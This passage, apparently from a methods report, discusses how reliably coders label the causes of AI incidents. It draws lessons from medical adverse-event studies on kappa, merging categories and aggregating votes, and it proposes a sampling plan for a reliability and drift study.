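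Projects can get both benefits by saving each coder's original labels before the discussion. *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization* (Okoniewska, Santana and colleagues, 2016) shows how much agreement can rise after discussion. Three physicians, working in pairs, judged whether medical care had caused the problems of 369 patients. Their kappa was 0.14 to 0.33 at first and 0.62 to 0.76 after they met and rated the cases again. The abstract includes only the later agreement, described there as good.

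### Merging categories

Coders usually agree more on broad categories than on narrow ones. In *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, two researchers classified 40 hospital investigations with a kappa of 0.95 for the main type of incident and 0.82 for what specifically went wrong. *Validation of a Drug-Related Problem Classification System* cites a similar gap for another scheme, with 0.68 for main categories and 0.58 for subcategories.

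In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients*, clinicians had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.55 when they only had to separate preventable events from the rest, but 0.30 to 0.40 when they had to separate "definitely" from "probably" preventable events. Merging those two categories increases agreement by removing the disputes between them, but it doesn't make clinicians better at telling such events apart. The results were similar with three sets of criteria.

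For the MIT entity label, the effect would depend on which options a project merged. Suppose two coders label 100 incidents with these results:

| | Coder B: AI | Coder B: human | Coder B: Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: AI | 50 | 8 | 6 |
| Coder A: human | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Coder A: Other | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The coders agree on 70 incidents, and kappa is 0.43. Merging the "AI" category with "Other" raises agreement to 82% and kappa to 0.52, while merging "human" with "Other" raises them to only 74% and 0.44.

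Merging two options into "not human" gives the higher agreement score but the less useful category. That category would combine chatbots that gave wrong answers with incidents that nobody could explain, so a regulator could do little with the total. Coders would agree perfectly if all three options were merged, but their labels would then contain no information about the cause.

Researchers can merge detailed labels later, but they can't split broad ones without rereading the reports. It is therefore better for coders to use the detailed labels and for the project to publish agreement for both detailed and broad labels. This takes more coding time, and some of the agreement figures for detailed labels will look bad.

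### Keeping the disagreement in the data

Some disagreements are worth recording because two coders who choose different causes may both be right, as with the failed steps in MP-Bench. A database could let coders record both causes. Bieringer and colleagues' security taxonomy similarly allows one incident to have several vulnerabilities and one vulnerability to lead to several incidents.

Letting coders assign several causes to an incident makes agreement harder to measure. Coders in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* could put a report in more than one category, but the researchers calculated kappa using only the main category because Cohen's formula allows one label per case. The kappa of 0.73 therefore doesn't measure agreement on the additional labels. AI incident projects could measure agreement on every cause by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each one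 and calculating agreement for each question.

Another option is to publish the share of coders who chose each label. If three of five coders chose "AI" and two chose "human", readers would see that the case was disputed. But they might mistake 60% for the probability that "AI" is correct. In the model that Forster and colleagues used, the probability that a case was an adverse event was close to zero if 9 of 30 physicians said it was, and 62% if 12 did. These probabilities depend on the physicians' error rates, and nobody has measured the error rates of AI incident coders.

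Human coders could also score the relevance of every category instead of selecting one, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests for models. These scores would suit the Spearman–Brown formula better than single-choice labels do. However, one coder's 70% may mean the same as another's 50%, so a project would have to check whether its coders use the scale in the same way.

Regulators and statisticians have good reasons to want a single label for each incident, even when coders disagree. They need totals that add up, include each incident only once, and can be compared with last year's. A legal duty also either applies to an incident or doesn't.

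The rule a project uses to turn divided votes into one count can greatly change the result. Suppose that for each of 100 incidents, three of five coders choose "AI" and two choose "human". A majority rule gives 100 incidents caused by AI and none caused by humans, while adding up the shares of the votes gives 60 and 40. The majority count is right if the minority made mistakes, but the shares are a better summary if both causes contributed. A project that needs one count can choose its rule in advance and publish the individual labels so that others can apply a different rule. This takes little extra work once several people have coded each incident.

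### A minimal reliability study

No published study has tested any of these remedies on the MIT causal labels with enough incidents to measure its effect. A modest study could provide a baseline.

It would begin with a random sample of incidents. To estimate agreement within a margin d, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

incidents, where p is the agreement they expect. For 80% agreement and a margin of five percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16/0.0025, or 246, so 250 would be a reasonable number. If the label divides the incidents evenly, kappa would be 0.60, with a margin of about 0.10 either way. Halving the margin would take about 980 incidents.

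A random sample of 250 incidents would include only about five pre-deployment cases, so the study needs extra ones. The AI Incident Database's taxonomy page lists 22 incidents as pre-deployment and perhaps 30 as "Other" for entity, intent or timing, and the study could include all of these. The classifier may have missed some pre-deployment cases, so the study could also include 50 of the 368 incidents that involve unreliable or discriminatory systems, where the flaw often existed before release.

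| Part of the sample | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Random incidents | 250 |
| Incidents already labelled "pre-deployment" or "Other" | About 50 |
| Incidents involving unreliable or discriminatory systems | 50 |
| Total | About 350 |

Researchers would have to report the extra cases separately or give them less weight, because otherwise rare labels would seem far more common than they are. They should also publish both percent agreement and kappa for each label, because either statistic alone can give a misleading comparison. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors agreed with one another on 92.9% of cases, but kappa was 0.12. The doctors agreed with the study team on 69.0% of a smaller set, but kappa was higher, at 0.37.

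At least three coders should label every incident, and none of them should have helped write the taxonomy or the rulebook. With three coders, researchers can compare each pair and notice if one person chooses "intentional" far more often than the others, whereas a disagreement between only two coders doesn't show whose reading is unusual. The coders should train only with materials available to any outside user, and practise on incidents that aren't in the sample.

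The coders would work alone, and the researchers would publish their labels before any discussion, reporting results separately for entity, intent and timing. The coders could then meet to correct mistakes, and a second set of labels would show what changed. Griffey and colleagues recommend that medical studies describe how they trained their reviewers, whether the reviewers worked independently, and what standard of causation they used. The same details would help readers of studies that classify AI incidents.

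To detect drift, coders would label a fixed set of the random incidents again every year without seeing the earlier labels. The number needed depends on how many labels change for any reason (c) and on the net shift the researchers want to detect (d):

n = (1.96√c + 0.84√(c − d²))²/d²

If coders change 25% of their intent labels, mostly through ordinary inconsistency, researchers would need about 200 incidents (194 before rounding) for an 80% chance of detecting a net shift of 10 percentage points towards "intentional". If each incident takes 20 minutes, the first study would take 350 hours of coding and each yearly check 200 hours.

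The yearly check for drift only works if the evidence stays the same, so the researchers would have to save the original reports and leave out later articles. At least one coder should also stay from year to year, because a new group might differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to drift. The old incidents can't show how people label new kinds of events, so the coders would also need to add some recent cases each year and report them separately.
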